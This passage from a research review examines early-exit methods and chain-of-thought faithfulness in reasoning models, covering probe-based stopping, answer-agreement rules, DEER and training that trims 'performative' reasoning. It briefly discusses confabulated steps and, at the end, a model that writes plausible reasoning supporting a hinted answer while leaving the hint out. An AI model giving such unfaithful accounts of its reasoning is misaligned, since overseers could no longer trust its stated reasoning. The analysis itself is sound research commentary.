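Li and colleagues replaced whole steps instead. They used 1,733 traces in which the only clear mismatch between the text and the logit lens was what they call a confabulated step, where the two disagree but the lens probability hardly changes. They replaced one such step with text of the same length from another trace, kept the other steps and forced an answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. It fell by 2.0 points when they instead replaced a step one or two places away, and by 2.1 points when they replaced a random step.

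They conclude that the model ignores the text of confabulated steps, but the average hides large effects in opposite directions. The replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on the logic problems of PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 on Tracking Shuffled Objects, so the model can't have been ignoring the text on those tasks. And since replacing a random step lowered accuracy by only about two points, the experiment mainly shows that a model can usually do without any single step when it has all the others.

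In a second test, Li and colleagues cut traces at a confabulated step and forced an answer there. These answers were correct 7.8 percentage points more often than answers forced at a random step of the same trace. But they chose the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so we would expect forced answers to do well there. The test also compares cuts only with each other, not with the finished trace. The advantage over a neighbouring step was 8.0 points on Logical Deduction but about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where Li and colleagues think the cut removes computation the model still needs.

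### Stopping when a probe is confident

Early exit is a more direct test because it removes all the later text and measures the resulting loss in accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their attention probe's confidence in one option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer. Scalena and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B when their probe had predicted the final stage for *k* sentences in a row, then forced an answer.

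| Study | Questions | Stopping point | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy kept (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU-Redux | 95% confidence | 68 | 97 |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | 80% confidence | 50 | 97 |
| Scalena and colleagues | MATH-500 | *k* = 1 | 39 | 89 |
| Scalena and colleagues | MATH-500 | *k* = 5 | 26 | 98 |

The abstract of Boppana and colleagues' paper reports different savings, up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". These are presumably other points on the same curves, but they are harder to interpret without exact accuracies. The thresholds in the table also differ between the benchmarks, and a user with new questions would have no such curves for choosing a threshold.

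Keeping 97 per cent of the original accuracy means losing nearly three correct answers in every hundred. In Scalena and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, full traces were right about 80 per cent of the time, so keeping 89 per cent of that accuracy means losing about nine percentage points. The same probe did worst on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent for a saving of only 6 per cent. It still did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, so it detects something about individual traces.

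This paper also gives two different figures for token savings, up to 55 per cent in the abstract and up to 35 per cent in the conclusion. The 55 per cent figure matches the results on how precisely the probes locate the boundary, which include tokens saved but not accuracy.

In their summary, Datta and colleagues say their linear probe saves 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lowers accuracy by less than 2 per cent. On numerical questions, they say it saves 1,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by roughly 4 per cent. Their detailed results for the general probe show a larger loss of accuracy and a smaller saving, but these results cover very few questions.

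In all three studies, stopping early lost some correct answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether this happened because later steps would have corrected a stable answer or because the probes triggered a stop before the answer was stable.

### Stopping when the answer repeats

A simpler rule, which needs no probe, is to force an answer at regular intervals and stop the reasoning once recent answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested 3,520 versions of this rule in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They varied how many recent answers were compared (from 1 to 30), what share had to agree (60, 80 or 100 per cent), how often an answer was forced and how early the reasoning could stop. They replayed the rules on saved traces from the two models in their suffix test, again using three sets of competition mathematics. They included the tokens in the forced answers in each rule's token count.

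Before seeing the results, they set three gates, each with a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum saving. They ran the same test on DEER, an existing early-exit method. DEER has the model write a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, such as the word "Wait", and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability.

| Gate | Largest loss allowed (points) | Smallest saving allowed (%) | Smallest loss of any agreement rule with that saving (points) | DEER's loss (points) | DEER's saving (%) |
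|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 28.2 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 20 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 29.6 |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 | 30 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 31.9 |

(A rule also had to save tokens in at least 70 or 80 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and random seed.)

None of the 3,520 rules passed any of the three gates, although 478 of the agreement rules had passed at least one on a separate set of training problems. A study with only one set of problems could easily have reported a success. DEER passed all three gates, and it also passed on held-out problems and on two other models.

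How badly the agreement rules failed depends on how the results are averaged. Mo and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, although two of them contributed only six and eight problems per run. With that weighting, the best rule with a loss of at most one point saved 0.2 per cent. If each problem counts equally instead, the best such rule saved 9.1 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent required.

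DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it measures and where, so Mo and colleagues varied the two separately. The table gives the largest saving for a loss of at most one point.

| | At fixed intervals or marked events (%) | At natural breaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in the answer | 13.9 | 28.3 |

Measuring confidence made the larger difference, probably because agreement between cuts doesn't measure how probable the answer is. If a model gives the answer 12 a probability of 35 per cent at ten cuts in a row, and every other answer a lower probability, an agreement rule would stop because the most probable answer is the same each time. A rule that required 90 per cent confidence would not stop there.

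Agreement may still be useful when combined with another signal. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* checks for agreement only after a detector finds successive reasoning steps redundant. According to Mo and colleagues, this saved about a quarter of the tokens without lowering accuracy. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which compares early-exit methods, lists DEER among those without a calibrated bound on their risk, so its losses aren't guaranteed to stay small on new questions.

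The savings also depend on how a provider runs the model. Mo and colleagues count the tokens the model writes but not those it rereads, which is reasonable if the program caches earlier results. Without a cache, agreement rules with fixed intervals would reread between 11 and 53 times as many tokens as the full traces contain, and DEER about four times as many. Models can also keep reasoning after the inserted end-of-thinking marker, which *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* examines for DEER and for the agreement method Dynasor. This extra reasoning reduces the savings and may partly explain why accuracy holds up.

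### What the stopped traces would have done

Mo and colleagues then applied a stopping rule to all 3,420 traces from the two models. The rule stops a trace after 12 identical answers in a row, forced 128 tokens apart. It saved 32 per cent of the tokens. Among traces that finished within the token limit, it stopped 2,045, and in 216 of these (10.6 per cent) the answer at the stop differed from the full trace's final answer.

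| Answer at the stop | Answer at the end of the full trace | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 155 |
| Correct | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 45 |

Stopping therefore prevented 155 corrections and preserved 16 correct answers that the model would later have lost. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance arises partly because over 90 per cent of these traces ended correctly, which left few that could have lost a correct answer. The figures also exclude traces that ran out of tokens. If those traces count as wrong, the figures become 155 corrections prevented and 57 correct answers preserved, which still favours continuing.

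Requiring more agreement helped only up to a point.

| Identical answers required | Stops at an answer the trace later left (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 92 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 60 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 32 |
| 24 | 7.0 | 13 |
| 30 | 7.2 | 8 |

These figures are consistent with the evidence that later text seldom matters. In 1,829 of the 2,045 stopped traces, the rest of the reasoning didn't change the answer. But continuing all 2,045 would have produced a net gain of 139 correct answers, or 6.8 percentage points. Checking can be worthwhile even if it leaves nine out of ten answers unchanged, because there is no way to tell beforehand which answers it will correct.

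Leaving aside the tokens it uses, another step is worth writing if we should expect the forced answer's chance of being correct to rise, or in Zhou and colleagues' terms, to have a positive drift. An unchanged answer shows only that the model's leading answer has been stable so far. The drift can still be positive if some of the stable answers are wrong and further reasoning tends to correct them.

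*Concise-9B* measures the loss from not knowing which answers will last. On the hard problems, stopping each of Qwen3.5-9B's traces exactly where its answer settled would keep every answer and use 44 per cent of the tokens. A rule that stopped after three matching answers, forced 2,048 tokens apart, used 45 per cent but lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. On the broader set, perfect stopping would use 35 per cent of the tokens, while the rule used 56 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

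In their audit of ten early-exit methods, Nguyen and colleagues describe traces in which the model reached a correct answer but kept reasoning, went wrong and never recovered. How often this happened varied considerably between benchmarks and models. Most of the methods, though, failed mainly because they stopped too early.

A model that ends its reasoning on its own may still stop too soon. Mo and colleagues cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which preventing a model from ending its reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 per cent.

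Later steps may also be useful when the answer stays the same. Scalena and colleagues suggest that they could help the model calibrate its confidence or answer follow-up questions, which forced answers don't measure. *Concise-9B* tests a related use, where the late part of a trace helps decide whether to trust its answer. The rule accepts a trace if its final answer matches the last two forced answers. Otherwise, it samples a second trace, and a third if the first two disagree. This solved 1,979 of 2,310 problems. Always sampling at least two traces solved 1,984 but used 50% more tokens.

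### Training models to stop sooner

Instead of interrupting a model, researchers can train it to write less after its answer has settled. *Drop the Act* does this with a probe and reinforcement learning. Parekh and Goyal train an attention probe on the original model's activations to recognise the steps after the first correct forced answer, which they count as performative.

During training, the model writes eight responses to each problem. A frozen copy of the original model then reads each response, and the probe scores the copy's activations. A correct response normally earns a reward, but any response whose average score is too high earns nothing. Because the activations come from the frozen copy, the model can lower its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

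The experiments used two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared this method with the same training without the probe.

| Task | Flagged as performative, ordinary training (%) | Flagged, with the probe (%) | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, with the probe (%) | Change in length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 | −19 |
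| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 | −4 |
| Tool use | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 | −18 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | +5 |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as a reduction of 11 to 100 per cent. The 100 per cent is a fall from three flagged responses in 500 to none, and on MMLU-Redux the number fell from eight to four. The confidence intervals for tool use overlap. Only the reduction on LiveCodeBench is large and clear, and accuracy there fell by about four problems out of 131. In the paper's main table, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rises from 30 to 37 per cent, but those figures are the highest values reached during training. Each condition had only one training run, so neither difference in accuracy is strong evidence.

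Parekh and Goyal used the same probe in training and to measure success, so they also had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming responses from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49 as faithful after ordinary training and 73 after training with the probe. In a second test, a judge compared pairs of responses and found the one from the ordinarily trained model more padded in 57 per cent of programming pairs and 72 per cent of tool-use pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

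A simple length penalty worked less well. It produced the shortest programming responses, but the share flagged as performative rose from 26.7 to 37.4 per cent. The penalty evidently cut useful reasoning at least as much as the rest.

Labeling everything after the first correct forced answer as surplus is a problem. Parekh and Goyal argue that this preserves self-correction, since any mistake the model repairs comes before that point. This is true of a finished trace with a known answer, but a model that learns to skip checks after reaching a correct answer may also skip them after reaching a wrong one. The reward for correct answers discourages this, since the model gets no reward when it misses a correction. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

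In *Concise-9B*, Lorup had Qwen3.5-9B solve each training problem four times, fine-tuned it on the two shortest correct solutions, then repeated the process once. The training used no probe or forced answers. About 9 per cent of the training examples came instead from having the model read its own four attempts and work out the answer again. On 8,983 new problems, the resulting model used 66 per cent as many tokens as the original, and its accuracy was 82.0 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for the original.

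Forced answers then showed which part of the reasoning had shrunk, on the hard problems and the broader set together.

| Thinking tokens per trace | Original model | After training | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer settled | 5,137 | 4,538 | −12 |
| After the answer settled | 7,506 | 3,692 | −51 |

So 86 per cent of the saving came from text after the answer had settled. The trained model also reached answers sooner. For each hard problem, Lorup forced the original model to answer at the length where the trained model had stopped. The original model was right on 866 problems and the trained model on 930. Some of this gap arises because a model tends to answer better when it finishes on its own than when it is forced to answer, but a gap of about 45 problems remained after Lorup adjusted for that.

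Shortening the reasoning made the model less accurate on the problems with the longest traces. When traces that had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens could continue to 80,000, the trained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, with a confidence interval from 1 to 49. The 279 competition problems accounted for 15 of that difference. The method also depends on the original model writing more than it needs to. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose traces were already fairly short, it saved only 1 to 4 per cent of tokens.

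### Is a trace with less surplus text more faithful?

*Drop the Act* distinguishes three meanings of "faithful". A trace is temporally faithful if the model stops writing once its answer is available, logically faithful if the stated reasoning implies the answer, and causally faithful if the visible steps produced the answer. The training targets only temporal faithfulness. A short proof can be temporally faithful even if it is invalid, and a valid proof is not temporally faithful if a long summary follows it.

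If the model never gives the correct answer when forced to answer, the trace has no commitment point, so none of its steps count as performative. On LiveCodeBench, a low probe score often means that the model failed to solve the problem. The third of responses with the lowest scores were right only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for the third with the highest scores.

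Shorter endings can still make a trace a better guide to when the answer formed. In *Concise-9B*, a text search found the first explicit statement of the answer after which every later statement agreed. The thinking after that statement fell from 1,176 to 437 tokens per trace. Subtracting these figures from the ones in the last table leaves about 6,300 tokens between settling on an answer and stating it in the original model, and about 3,300 in the trained one. The model therefore spent roughly half as long on text that had not yet disclosed its answer. (The search recognises only explicit wording, so a careful reader might have inferred the answer earlier in both cases.)

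None of this shows that the remaining text gives the model's real reasons. If a model is given a hint, it may write a page of plausible chemistry to support the hinted answer. Training could shorten that page to two sentences that still leave out the hint.
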